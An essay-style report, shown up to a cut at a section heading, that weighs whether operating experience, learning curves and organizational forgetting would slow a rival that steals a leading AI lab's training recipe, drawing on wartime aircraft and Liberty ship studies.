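# Learning curves and organizational forgetting as barriers to copying large-scale AI training

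## Whether a stolen training recipe would be enough

A training recipe is the recorded instructions for making an AI model: the architecture, the mix of data, the settings and their schedules, and in fuller versions the code. A rival that steals the recipe of a leading laboratory (the incumbent) skips much of the research behind it. The rival may still fail to make the model, or make it much later than it hoped, because following the recipe means running thousands of processors on a single job for weeks or months, which the rival, unlike the incumbent, may never have done.

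As an organization makes more of a product, production gets cheaper and less faulty, which economists call the learning curve. Some of that gain can be lost when output stops or people leave, which they call organizational forgetting. The classic measurements come from aircraft and ship production. Whether the same pattern protects an AI laboratory after a theft, and for how long, depends on several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

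### What a training run is

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, every processor in the cluster (usually a GPU, a chip that does many multiplications at once) does its share of the work and exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin. One broken machine can therefore stop the whole cluster. Foreman (2026) calculates in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory, that if each machine breaks down about once a year, a job running on 16,000 of them will have about 44 breakdowns a day.

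*MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, gives the example of the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs over 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a job that used 9,600 GPUs for three months. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI expects leading laboratories to have data centers with millions of GPUs soon, far more than either of these runs used.

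Operators recover from the breakdowns using checkpoints, which are saved copies of the run's state. Each includes the weights, the working memory of the procedure that adjusts them, and the point the run has reached in the data. After a failure, the operators replace the bad machine and resume from the last checkpoint, losing whatever the cluster computed since then. Saving also takes time. For a model of 20 billion parameters, Foreman measured a checkpoint of 232 gigabytes and a stall of about 24 seconds for each plain save. Operators therefore have to choose an interval that balances the time spent saving against the work lost in crashes. A run's effective training time is the share of elapsed time in which it makes progress that it keeps.

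The first phase is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance starts with a small warm-up run to test changes to the algorithm, does the main training on a broad corpus, shifts the data towards mathematics, code and science, lengthens the inputs, and sometimes finishes with further training on selected material. Engineers keep changing the code throughout, partly because settings that did well in small tests often do poorly at full size. Reinforcement learning follows: the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. This needs its own equipment, especially the simulated settings in which the model makes its attempts. Epoch AI thinks even a laboratory that trains on a stronger model's outputs will probably still have to build that equipment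 and do the reinforcement learning.

People have to watch a training run and fix its faults. Foreman tells newcomers to expect a program that "you babysit for weeks". Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, a job advertisement, is for people who can trace a fault anywhere from a hardware error to the model's behaviour in training, and who will take calls on evenings and weekends during a production run.

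### Recipe, hardware and experience

To turn a stolen recipe into a model, a rival also needs computing hardware and operating experience. It needs the training data too, since a recipe records the data mix but not the text itself, though data raises separate problems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, notes that a recipe is useful only to someone with the means to execute it.

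A training recipe is easy to carry out of a company. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that a spy would want the ten most useful kilobytes of a month's research, whereas a model's weights take up about two terabytes. He estimates that around a thousand employees of a leading US company could probably reproduce such secrets from memory. These are a forecaster's guesses, and a full recipe with working code is much larger than ten kilobytes of ideas. But code is also easy to copy. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, quotes the indictment of a Google employee who allegedly pasted source files into Apple Notes, converted them to PDFs and uploaded them. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that US AI companies remain vulnerable to intrusions and insiders through which Chinese companies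 could acquire algorithmic secrets. It is therefore reasonable to begin by assuming that the theft has succeeded.

Hardware means the cluster: chips, the network that joins them, storage, buildings and power. A rival can buy or rent it if export controls and budgets allow.

Operating experience is the skill an organization has gained by running large training jobs itself. Part of it may be tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully write down. For example, a cook may know from the sound of a pan that the heat is too high, but someone who has only read the cook's recipe would not.

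In a discussion of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, a speaker said that when a run looks really bad, it turns out fine "probably about half the time", according to the transcript annotated in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. Halting the cluster at every such alarm wastes weeks, but ignoring a real problem may spoil the model. Operators can compare an alarm with what happened in past runs, but a recipe that lists the correct settings may contain none of that history.

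### The argument in four premises

The case for a barrier runs as follows.

1. Organizations get better at large training runs by doing them.
2. What they learn is not in the stolen material.
3. The rival cannot soon get it by purchase or automation.
4. Rebuilding it takes long compared with the time for which the recipe stays valuable.

If all four premises hold, a rival that steals the recipe will still be well behind because it lacks experience. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent. This calculation is too crude because each premise can be partly true. For example, if half of what the incumbent learned is in files that the thief also took, the delay is shorter but does not disappear. Still, the calculation is a reason not to accept the whole argument just because premise 1 is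 plausible.

Premise 1 requires that an organization's training runs improve because of its own past runs. Runs can also improve each year because chips, networks and free software get better, but those gains help a newcomer as much as a veteran, so a rival would not lack them.

Premise 2 depends on how much of its experience the incumbent writes down. Anthropic's job advertisement promises recruits institutional knowledge that will "compound in ways that can't be easily transferred", though recruiters have an incentive to say so. The same advertisement lists documenting "debugging approaches, and lessons learned" among the engineer's duties, which would put some of that experience into files that a thief can copy. However, many problems are specific to one cluster. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the makers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, were starting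 a training run, it took over eight hours because processes blocked one another's access to the data. Another laboratory's recipe is unlikely to contain the fix. That laboratory's veterans wouldn't know it in advance either, but they might have a better idea of where to look. So if premise 2 is true, the thief probably lacks general skill in diagnosis more than a set of known fixes.

Premise 3 would fail if a rival could hire the right people, rent a cluster from a provider whose own staff keep it running, or hand the work to software. Software can already do some of this work. On a Friday evening in May 2026, a job at Argonne stopped producing output without an error message. According to Foreman, after half an hour a monitoring program killed the job, replaced a machine and restarted the job with nobody attending. The tool is public, so anyone can download a program that does something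 operators used to have to know how to do. Premise 3 therefore holds only if the work that remains after many such tools is still the hard part.

Premise 4 compares the delay in using a stolen recipe with the time the recipe stays useful, so the length of the delay alone does not show how much of the benefit a rival loses. Suppose the recipe would keep the rival ahead of its own research for two years. With a three-month delay, the rival would lose an eighth of the benefit. If the field moves so fast that the recipe is out of date in six months, the same delay would remove half the benefit, and a six-month delay would make the theft worthless.

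Aschenbrenner, who worries about theft more than most, does not expect the barrier to stop China. Speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, he distinguished the basic approach, which takes a minute to explain, from the many details that make it work and from a bottom layer of large-scale engineering, which he called "more like tacit knowledge". He expects China to learn the engineering: "It's engineering schlep, and they're going to figure out how to do it." When Patel asked why a country able to do that could not also work out the secret methods, Aschenbrenner began his answer with "I don't know" and then cited the German atomic project, which took a wrong path because it lacked one measurement. The analogy supports guarding secrets, but it is not evidence that the engineering is quick to learn. He may well be right that a determined rival would learn it, but he did not say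 how long that would take, so premise 4 could still hold.

### When the incumbent's experience gives out

The incumbent's experience may fade, though the argument so far has assumed that it lasts. People leave, tools change, and a laboratory can go a long while between its largest runs. Experience may also fail to carry over to a larger run. In the discussion that Lockwood annotates, OpenAI's chief system architect said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same software and systems as GPT-4, because the new model needed more computing power than any single OpenAI cluster could supply.

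Fading experience and a new scale would both weaken the barrier, because the gap between the incumbent's experience and the rival's is what protects the incumbent. If experience fades, the incumbent has to relearn before its next model, so its lead shrinks whether or not the rival improves. If the incumbent was a beginner at that scale when it first followed its own recipe, the time it took already included a beginner's mistakes, and a rival that makes similar mistakes may not take much longer. The rival also knows that a training run of that size can succeed, which the incumbent did not.

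### Missing experience and missing chips

A rival that lags after a theft may simply be short of chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and a gap of that size would slow the most skilled operators in the world. The length of a run shows where each handicap enters:

run time = computation required ÷ (number of chips × useful speed per chip × effective training time)

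A shortage of chips reduces their number or their rated speed. Inexperience reduces the share of that speed the operators manage to use, as well as the effective training time. It also adds time that the formula leaves out, through false starts and abandoned runs. The share of speed used can vary widely. The newsletter Latent Space gives about 30 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum for an older model, Megatron-Turing NLG, while its guest, the investor Anjney Midha, puts the best current practice at 60 to 70 percent. The hardware differs between those cases, so experience cannot explain the whole difference.

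A hypothetical example shows how fewer chips and less experience combine to slow a rival. Suppose a training run needs 90 days of uninterrupted progress on the incumbent's cluster. The incumbent makes useful progress 90 percent of the time, so it finishes in 100 days. A rival with the same chips that makes progress only 60 percent of the time finishes in 150. A rival with half the chips and the incumbent's skill needs 200 days, and one with half the chips that makes progress 60 percent of the time needs 300. That last rival takes 200 days longer than the incumbent. Having fewer chips would add 100 days by itself, and inexperience would add 50. The other 50 come from the combination, because a smaller cluster takes longer to make up for wasted time.

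The delay considered here is the extra time a rival would take because of inexperience, compared with a practised operator using the same hardware. It excludes the training run itself, which would take time even if experience made no difference. As Epoch AI points out, even a company that knew a competitor's methods at once would need a new run of, say, three months.

In practice, the shortages of chips and experience make each other worse. A laboratory with few chips does few large runs, so it gets little practice. Its chips may also be of a different make. Patel suggested to Aschenbrenner that export controls would leave China with somewhat different hardware and code to rewrite. In that case, even people hired from the incumbent would arrive with habits only partly suited to the new system.

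### What depends on the answer

*Situational Awareness* says that stealing US laboratories' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much to China as a cluster ten or more times larger. It also says that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful systems safe, while a lead of one to two months would mean a headlong race. These are Aschenbrenner's judgments, not measurements, but they show why the length of the delay matters. A laboratory might be 18 months ahead when a rival with enough chips steals everything the laboratory has written down. If the rival's lack of experience is no obstacle, the lead falls to about the length of a training run, perhaps three months. If it delays the rival by a further nine months, the laboratory keeps a lead of a year.

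It is harder to judge whether defenders can rely on those nine months than whether the delay is likely. A laboratory that relied on it might focus on guarding its incident records and keeping its senior operators, and worry less about protecting the recipe itself. A government might assume that it had time to respond between discovering a theft and seeing the copied model appear. If the copy appeared sooner, neither could undo the theft. A best guess may be enough for forecasting the race, but someone deciding how much to spend on security needs to know what delay would hold even against a capable, well-staffed rival, and that could be much shorter.

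## How production improves with experience

The case for a barrier to copying begins with the premise that organizations get better at large training runs by doing them. Economists have studied the same claim about factories for most of a century and still disagree about how much of the improvement comes from experience. Lapré notes in *Inside the Learning Curve* that the gains shrink as an organization's experience grows.

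### The formula

The usual way to write the learning curve is

unit cost = A × E^(−b)

E is the experience stock, which in the simplest version is the number of units the organization has made so far, including the current one. A is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast the cost falls. Doubling E multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large E was to begin with. The learning rate, which is the percentage that each doubling takes off the cost, is therefore

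learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. Each further 20 percent cut requires more additional units than the last. Going from 51 to 41 takes another eight units, and a firm that has made 1,000 units has to make 1,000 more to cut its unit cost by another 20 percent.

This shape favours latecomers. Suppose a veteran's 16th unit costs 41 and a newcomer's first costs 100. If each then makes three more, the newcomer's unit cost falls to 64 and the veteran's only to 39, so the gap shrinks from 59 to 25.

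The result also depends on where the count starts, because a producer rarely begins with no relevant experience. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, a study of US production in the Second World War, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) estimated that manufacturers had made about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. They therefore credited every aircraft model with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. For the P-61 Black Widow, of which the US made 680, they counted as if 136 had already been built. In the example above, a newcomer whose earlier work was equivalent to seven units of practice would make its first unit for 51 instead of 100. A rival that has already trained smaller models similarly starts with some experience, though it is unclear how many small runs provide as much experience as one large run.

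### From Wright's aircraft to the Flying Fortress

T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the classic version of the curve in 1936. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane apparently inspired him. He had little data, with fewer than 150 planes in one case and fewer than 40 in another. He found that labour per plane fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number built. Many later studies of aircraft have found the same figure.

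Sources disagree about which cost Wright's learning curve describes. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, an Air Force thesis, reads his hypothesis as describing the average labour cost of all the planes made so far, whereas Mishina reads it as estimating the cost of the Nth plane. Suppose the first plane costs 100. If the average follows a 20 percent curve, the first two planes average 80, so the second costs 60. If the curve instead describes each plane's own cost, the second costs 80. A learning rate copied from an old source can therefore be far off if the reader doesn't check which cost it describes.

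Wright did not call his result a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that only one of Wright's three explanations is unambiguously about an organization learning, namely that workers become more proficient. Another is that a longer production run spreads the cost of setting up machines over more planes, which would benefit even a firm that had nothing left to learn. The third is that more tooling and standard procedures let a factory use less skilled labour.

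Mishina notes that this closely resembles Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which ten workers divided about eighteen operations and made 48,000 pins a day, though none could have made 20 a day alone. Smith attributed the gain to scale, because a factory that sells enough pins can divide the work. It matters whether scale or past output explains the curve, because a rival with enough money can have scale from the start but can't buy years of past output in the same way.

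The Boston Consulting Group was less careful than Wright when it claimed in 1968 that costs fall by 20 to 30 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, and that the decline continues "without limit". Thompson agrees that costs nearly always fall as cumulative output rises, but he argues that there is not yet enough direct evidence that the organization is learning and that this learning gives it a strategic advantage.

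Learning curves mattered to the US military because it needed to estimate the cost of weapons. Alchian (1963), in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, recalls that when he was estimating the cost of alternative weapon systems in 1948, wartime aircraft data showed that it was a potentially embarrassing error to relate cost to the rate of output and ignore how many items the factory had made. He finished the paper, which covered 22 airframe factories, for the RAND Corporation by 1949, but it was published 14 years later. Lafond and colleagues extended his data and fitted a separate curve to each plant and product with enough observations. The curves differ greatly in steepness, partly because some producers improved faster and partly because short series give noisy estimates. Even one industry in one war had no single learning rate, so applying Wright's 20 percent to AI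 training is a guess. Some early researchers also doubted the form of the curve. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, examined whether the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, as the formula implies.

One of the 22 factories Alchian studied was Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which made the B-17 bomber. Mishina later studied it because the bomber's design hardly changed once mass production began and the plant made almost nothing else. The five planes Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316. The standard formula fits these data well, with b equal to 0.472, or a learning rate of 27.9 percent.

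But Boeing was by then cutting output and converting the plant to the newer B-29 bomber. The B-17s it delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each, 39 percent more than in August. Cumulative output can only rise, so under the formula hours should have kept falling. The conversion may have disrupted the work, and the plant may have lost some of its skill, but hours would also be expected to rise if the savings had come from a high rate of output all along. According to Lafond and colleagues, Mishina concluded that cumulative production was not the source of the savings.

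In their own data, however, the hours Ford needed to build each M-20 armoured car kept falling more or less continuously, even though output peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. They say that Mishina's finding does not hold across their data as a whole. The armoured car is good evidence that scale is not the full explanation, but it does not rule out improvements that would have come with time anyway.

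### The Liberty ships

Economists long thought the US Liberty ship programme gave them much better evidence on how production improves with experience than single factories did. The government began the programme in 1941 to build cargo ships to one standard design. Over four years, 16 shipyards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships, or about 2,700 counting tankers and other variants. The yards were largely new, and most of the workers had not built ships before. Many separate organizations were therefore making the same product, starting at different dates with little experience, and the government's orders depended more on the war than on the price.

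At Calship, a yard in Los Angeles, the first Liberty ship took 273 days and 1.73 million hours of labour. The last, in May 1944, took 48 days and about 475,000 hours. In 1945 the economist Allan Searle calculated that each doubling of a yard's output cut the labour per ship by 12 to 24 percent. The economist Robert Lucas later called the Liberty ship programme the best evidence he knew of for this kind of improvement, and praised "the cleanness of the experiment".

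In 1965, Leonard Rapping found evidence that shipyards learned from experience. He related each yard's monthly output to its hours of labour, the number of berths in which it could build ships, the calendar date, and how much the yard had produced before. The exponent on past production averaged 0.23 over his six versions of the model, so a yard with twice the experience got about 17 percent more shipping from the same labour and berths, or used about 15 percent less of both per ship. The calendar date made no significant difference, which suggests that yards did not improve simply because better methods were spreading through the country.

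Thompson had examined the yards' records in the National Archives well before his 2012 review. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, reports that Rapping had urged "extreme caution" about his own results, and that later writers rarely repeated the warning. Rapping had no figures for equipment, so he used the number of berths instead, which hardly changed at any one yard even though the equipment around them changed a great deal. At Calship, the funds approved at the start were only about a third of the eventual investment. In January 1942, after the yard had laid 19 keels, the government approved $2.8 million for more prefabrication buildings and welding equipment. In June it approved another $1.9 million, partly for cranes that could lift larger sections. Investment rose along with cumulative output, so leaving equipment out of the calculation made gains from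 new equipment look like gains from experience.

Managers may have needed experience to see which equipment they lacked, in which case the new cranes would be a result of learning. The vice-chairman of the commission in charge of the programme gave this view some support when he told Congress that requests for money often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted". Thompson answers that the major investments followed directly on increases in orders. The $2.8 million came on the same day as a contract for 109 more ships, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. This seems to explain when the money arrived, but it is less convincing about why managers spent it on prefabrication and welding, and those choices may partly reflect learning.

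The archives also show that Calship laid its first keel while much of the yard was still under construction, so it built its first ships using methods quite unlike its later mass production. Thompson estimates that low labour productivity on roughly the first dozen ships may explain half of the growth in productivity. An AI laboratory could easily overestimate how much it had learned if it compared its first training run on a half-finished cluster with its fifth on a working one and attributed the whole difference to skill.

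Some of the apparent learning in Liberty ship production came from lower-quality work. More than a tenth of the ships developed fractures, some of them disastrous, because supervision was poor and pay rewarded fast welding. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack.

In the 1997 version, Thompson attributes a large majority of Calship's gain to added capital. He attributes a smaller but significant part to lower quality, and some to fuller use of capacity and changes in employment. Learning, he says, explains almost none of the rest. Lafond and colleagues describe his published 2001 article more mildly, as finding that earlier studies had largely overestimated learning and that productivity rose mostly because of capital. The milder version is safer, because the detailed figures come from one yard and a comparison of seven yards gives the argument only mixed support. The four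 yards with above-average productivity had 41 tons of crane capacity per berth, against 27 for the other three. However, Bethlehem-Fairfield, which had spent the most on machinery per berth, was one of the less productive three. Searle also found that rates of improvement differed more between yards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered.

Thompson's correction matters for a stolen recipe because a rival can buy equipment. If a leading laboratory's runs have improved mainly because it bought better networks and more spare machines, a rival with the same equipment already has most of the improvement. Only the improvement that equipment doesn't explain would delay the rival, and at Calship this was much smaller than the raw curve suggested.

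### Why experience is hard to isolate

In most growing industries, as in the shipyards, cumulative output, the rate of output, investment and the calendar date all increase together while cost falls. Regression, the standard statistical method for splitting an outcome between several causes, works only if the causes sometimes move separately.

Falling cost can also be the cause of rising output. If a product gets cheaper for any reason, customers buy more of it, producers make more, and cumulative output grows. Lafond and colleagues explain how badly this can mislead with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. In the model, cost depends on experience and also falls over time for outside reasons:

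unit cost = c₀ × E^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here c₀ is a constant, t is time and a is the yearly rate of outside progress. Demand grows at a rate d by itself, and rises by a further ε percent whenever the price falls by 1 percent. If output grows steadily, experience ends up growing at the same rate. An analyst who then explains cost by experience alone will not find b. The exponent that comes out is

apparent b = (a + b × d) ÷ (a × ε + d)

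The apparent b equals the true b if there is no outside progress. But suppose nobody learns from production, so the true b is zero, and cost falls by 5 percent a year because other industries supply better materials. Demand grows by 15 percent a year and does not respond to price. The apparent b is then 5 ÷ 15, or one third, which means a learning rate of about 21 percent. The analyst would find Wright's curve in an industry with no learning. The result is the same if demand has no growth of its own but rises by 3 percent for each 1 percent cut in price. In that case, the fall in cost causes all of the growth in experience.

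Adding the date to the regression often fails to separate the effect of experience from that of other changes over time. Experience is a running total, so it largely smooths out the ups and downs of monthly output, and its logarithm rises in nearly a straight line with the date. The analyst can then attribute almost any share of the improvement to either one, and small changes in the method produce very different estimates. AI training seems hard to study this way because the leading laboratories' spending, chips, software and number of past runs have all been growing at once.

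### What the war showed about time and experience

Lafond and colleagues used data from the war to get around both problems. The government ordered weapons because it needed them at the front, so a fall in cost had little effect on how many it bought. Output also rose steeply and then fell, which separated the effect of experience from the effect of time better than steady growth would have. The separation is imperfect because experience and time still moved together fairly closely in all their data.

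They assembled three datasets. The first covers labour hours at monthly intervals for 124 series on aircraft, 5 on ships and 23 on Ford products, mostly vehicles. The second gives the total unit cost of 523 military products at two dates, early and late in the war, and comes partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third is an index of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated how much cost fell with experience and how much it fell per month regardless of experience. The table shows their exponents converted into learning rates.

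| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Share of the total fall that went with time |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 14% | 33% |
| Total unit cost | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7% | 54% |

The published version of the study, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions". When the researchers left time out and used the traditional method on the labour data, they got the familiar 20 percent per doubling. The effect of experience therefore holds up under a fairly demanding test, but it is smaller than the traditional figure.

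Learning rates for labour differ greatly from those for total cost, so a rate taken from the aircraft literature may overstate how fast total cost falls. Most of the labour data comes from aircraft, an industry that was improving unusually fast. The classic studies also mostly counted labour hours, and a factory that replaces workers with machines reduces its hours more than its total cost.

When each product has its own time trend, the labour estimate holds but the effect of experience on contract prices disappears. The new price estimate is too imprecise, however, to rule out the original figure. Under different assumptions about pre-war experience, time often accounts for more of the improvement, but the researchers think its share could not plausibly exceed about 70 percent.

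A latecomer shares in much of the improvement that came with time, so only the improvement that came with experience could be a barrier. The table gives a rough idea of its size. A producer with one sixteenth of the leader's experience would need 83 percent more hours per unit on the labour estimate, which is a serious handicap, but its total unit cost would be only 17 percent higher on the estimate for that measure. These figures assume that a curve measured for one product over time also describes the gap between two organizations, which it may not.

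### Practice by workers and tuning by engineers

Even the part of the improvement that is correlated with experience may not come from practice. Lafond and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of learning on the job from that of research and development that grows with production.

Practice improves individual performance. Psychologists have found curves of the same shape for people rolling cigars or reading upside-down text, in experiments where the direction of cause and effect is clear. An aircraft plant seems to fit the same pattern, since wages made up 60 percent of the cost of an airframe by one estimate that Mishina cites. Welders in a Liberty yard also got a great deal of practice, since welding was about a third of the direct labour and each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints.

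Mishina also describes a reading in which the workers' skill stays the same and the engineers learn. Each unit produced gives the engineers information about what goes wrong on the factory floor, and they change the product or the process so that an ordinary worker can do the job more easily. This kind of learning should matter most where machines do most of the work. A study of chemical products by Sinclair and colleagues, summarized by Lafond and colleagues, found that cost followed experience most closely for products with their own process research projects. Sinclair and colleagues argue that past production affects how much a firm stands to gain from such research. If so, a firm does more research on the products it makes in large quantities, and some of the cost reduction attributed to cumulative output comes from that research.

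AI training is much closer to the chemical plant than to the shipyard. Processors do the repeated work, and no worker performs a step by hand. A laboratory makes only a few very large models, and its engineers keep changing the code while a run is under way, as Wan and colleagues reported of ByteDance. The chemical plant and shipyard studies do not cover AI, so the comparison rests only on how the work is organized. If it is right, much of the incumbent's learning consists of process changes, which are much easier to write down than a welder's manual skill. The stolen files are then more likely to contain some of that experience.

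Improvement may be slow where the parts of a system depend on one another. Lafond and colleagues mention a similar explanation for why learning rates differ so much between products. Engineers often improve a product by trial and error, one part at a time. In a more complex design, a change to one part requires matching changes to others, and it is less likely that all of them will succeed together. A large training run seems to fit this description, since a change that speeds up the network may disrupt how the software saves checkpoints.

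Dealing with breakdowns is the part of AI training most like welding, because it is repeated so often. By Foreman's calculation, a job on 16,000 machines would have 44 breakdowns a day, so a newcomer would deal with about 600 in its first two weeks. If the effort per breakdown fell 20 percent each time the number handled doubled, the 600th would take about an eighth of the effort of the first. An incumbent that had handled 5,000 would be only three doublings ahead. Routine repairs are therefore unlikely to hold a newcomer back for long, but it would take much longer to learn tasks that come up once per run, such as deciding whether to abandon a model that is training badly.

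The size of the incumbent's advantage depends heavily on how experience is measured. Suppose the incumbent has completed five large runs, each using four times as much computing as the one before, and the rival has completed one run as large as the latest of these. If experience is measured in runs, the rival has a fifth as much as the incumbent, and at a learning rate of 20 percent its costs are 68 percent higher. If experience is measured in total computing, the rival has three quarters as much, and at the same learning rate its costs are only 10 percent higher.

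## How organizations lose what they have learned

The simplest learning curve gives old production as much weight as new, which is implausible for most factories. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) gives the example of Boeing, which built 747s rapidly in the early 1970s. Benkard doubts that those planes affected Boeing's later costs as much as the ones it built in the early 1990s, because few of the original workers were likely to still be at the company.

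How much organizational forgetting affects an incumbent's lead depends on how fast experience fades. Published estimates range from losing nearly all of it within a year to losing none.

### The forgetting equation

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced the usual formula in 1990, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*:

E(t) = λE(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the experience stock in month t, and q(t−1) is the number of units the organization made in the previous month. The retention factor, λ, is the share of the stock that remains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, nothing is lost and E is cumulative output. If λ is 0.96, the organization loses 4 percent of its stock every month and adds the previous month's output.

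With steady output, the stock stops growing once each month's loss equals each month's production. At that level, which can be written E*, the stock is the same from one month to the next, so E* = λE* + q, and therefore

E* = q ÷ (1 − λ)

A factory that makes four planes a month will approach a stock of experience equivalent to 100 planes if λ is 0.96, but only 16 if λ is 0.75. As its experience levels off, its unit cost stops falling too, even if it keeps producing for decades. To raise this ceiling, E*, the factory has to produce faster. Doubling monthly output doubles E*. If no experience fades, there is no ceiling, and a factory that has made 200 planes has the same experience whether it took two years or ten.

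The retention factor also determines how quickly the stock approaches its ceiling. At 0.96, a new factory reaches half the ceiling in about 17 months, and a factory that stops producing loses half its stock in the same time. At 0.75, both take about two and a half months.

### Why experience fades

A single retention factor covers several kinds of loss. People leave, and those who stay get out of practice. Organizations lose records or never make them. Techniques also go out of date.

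Benkard shows how departures alone could produce the equation. Suppose a firm counts how many times its current employees have done each task in building a plane. If 4 percent of the workforce leaves each month, and the leavers are as experienced as the average worker, the count falls by 4 percent and λ is 0.96. If the leavers have only half the average experience, the firm would have to lose 8 percent of its workforce each month for the same effect.

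A firm can also lose experience while keeping its people. At Lockheed, the aircraft maker that Benkard studied, the union contract gave senior workers "bumping rights". They could take junior colleagues' jobs in a layoff, and they had a claim to better jobs that opened up. One vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. The company might still employ the person who knew how to fit a particular part but have someone else fitting it.

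Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, reviewed psychological research suggesting that people forget little of a skill like riding a bicycle but a good deal of a procedure like operating a computer. The loss depends on how much they had learned and how much time has passed, not on how fast they learned it. Slow production makes forgetting worse. Workers on a large airliner may spend four weeks on one assembly, so they rarely repeat some tasks.

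Knowledge can also become obsolete when a change of equipment or product leaves an organization with no use for a technique it remembers perfectly. In the equation, this looks the same as any other loss, because past production no longer helps with new production. But the cause matters to a rival, which may be able to hire people who leave the incumbent and never has to acquire obsolete skills.

### Thirteen shipyards

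Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated a monthly retention factor of about 0.75 for 13 yards in the wartime Liberty ship programme. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep only 3.2 percent of its experience. Benkard puts the estimates from the early studies, including one of service franchises, between 0.75 and 0.85. At 0.85, about 14 percent would remain after a year.

Labour turnover, the most obvious explanation, had no significant effect in their results. The skill may have been in the yards' procedures and management more than in individual welders, but it would then be odd for it to disappear so fast. Or the estimate may have picked up something other than forgetting. Changes in equipment had made the same yards seem to learn more than they did, and other changes might have made them seem to forget.

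### Lockheed's 250 airliners

Benkard had better data. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners between 1970 and 1984, and gave him the direct labour hours for each of the first 238. Airlines ordered erratically, so Lockheed's annual output ranged from four planes to 42. With such uneven output, the experience stock in the forgetting equation behaves very differently from cumulative output. Lockheed also used the same plants throughout and, according to Benkard, changed its process very little. New equipment is therefore less likely to have distorted the results than in the shipyards, though he had little investment data to check this.

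Lockheed's L-1011 at first followed an ordinary learning curve. Plane number 112, in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours per plane then rose, peaking at number 181, completed in March 1980. A standard learning curve fits the first 112 planes well and gives a learning rate of 30 percent, but over the whole series the fit is poor and the estimated rate falls to 18 percent.

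Adding a retention factor to the standard model explained about three quarters of the variation that the model had left unexplained. In Benkard's preferred version, the monthly retention factor λ is 0.96, so 61 percent of the stock of experience remains after a year.

He considered other explanations for the rise in hours. A strike in the last three months of 1977 hardly affected Lockheed's schedule because the company was building so few planes by then, and hours peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high again. A model in which productivity also changes over time fits better than the standard learning curve, but it requires Lockheed's technology to have got steadily worse.

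Part of the rise came from a new version of the plane. The L-1011-500, which Lockheed began producing in 1978, had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different galley and cargo layout. Benkard gave each version its own experience stock and estimated how much building one version added to the other's stock. Each plane counted as 0.70 of a plane towards the other version, which he interprets to mean that about 70 percent of the production tasks were the same. He estimates that the first -500 took about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the older type would have, and that building the two in equal numbers would keep labour hours about 11 percent higher than building only one.

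He was surprised that so little experience carried over between two similar planes built in the same plants, and he treats 70 percent as an upper limit for what carries over between entirely different aircraft. When he assumed that everything carried over, his estimate of λ fell to 0.952, which would leave 55 percent of the stock of experience after a year instead of 61 percent, because some unfamiliarity with the new plane then looked like forgetting.

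The close fit does not settle the case for forgetting, because a model without forgetting fits almost as well overall. That model assumes that every plane became harder to build once Lockheed was making two versions. Benkard rejects it because of the timing. The -500 took more and more labour for about two years after its introduction, even though output was rising and the range of models had not changed. Labour hours for the two versions then converged, as expected if workers were gaining experience of both. These details favour forgetting, but they come from a few years at one company, and something else may have gone wrong there at the time.

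If Benkard is right, the pace of production matters as well as the total. He calculates that building the same number of planes, all of a single version, at 40 a year instead of 20 would have cut the average labour per plane by about 13 percent, because Lockheed would have had less time to forget between planes.

### Why learning and forgetting have to be estimated together

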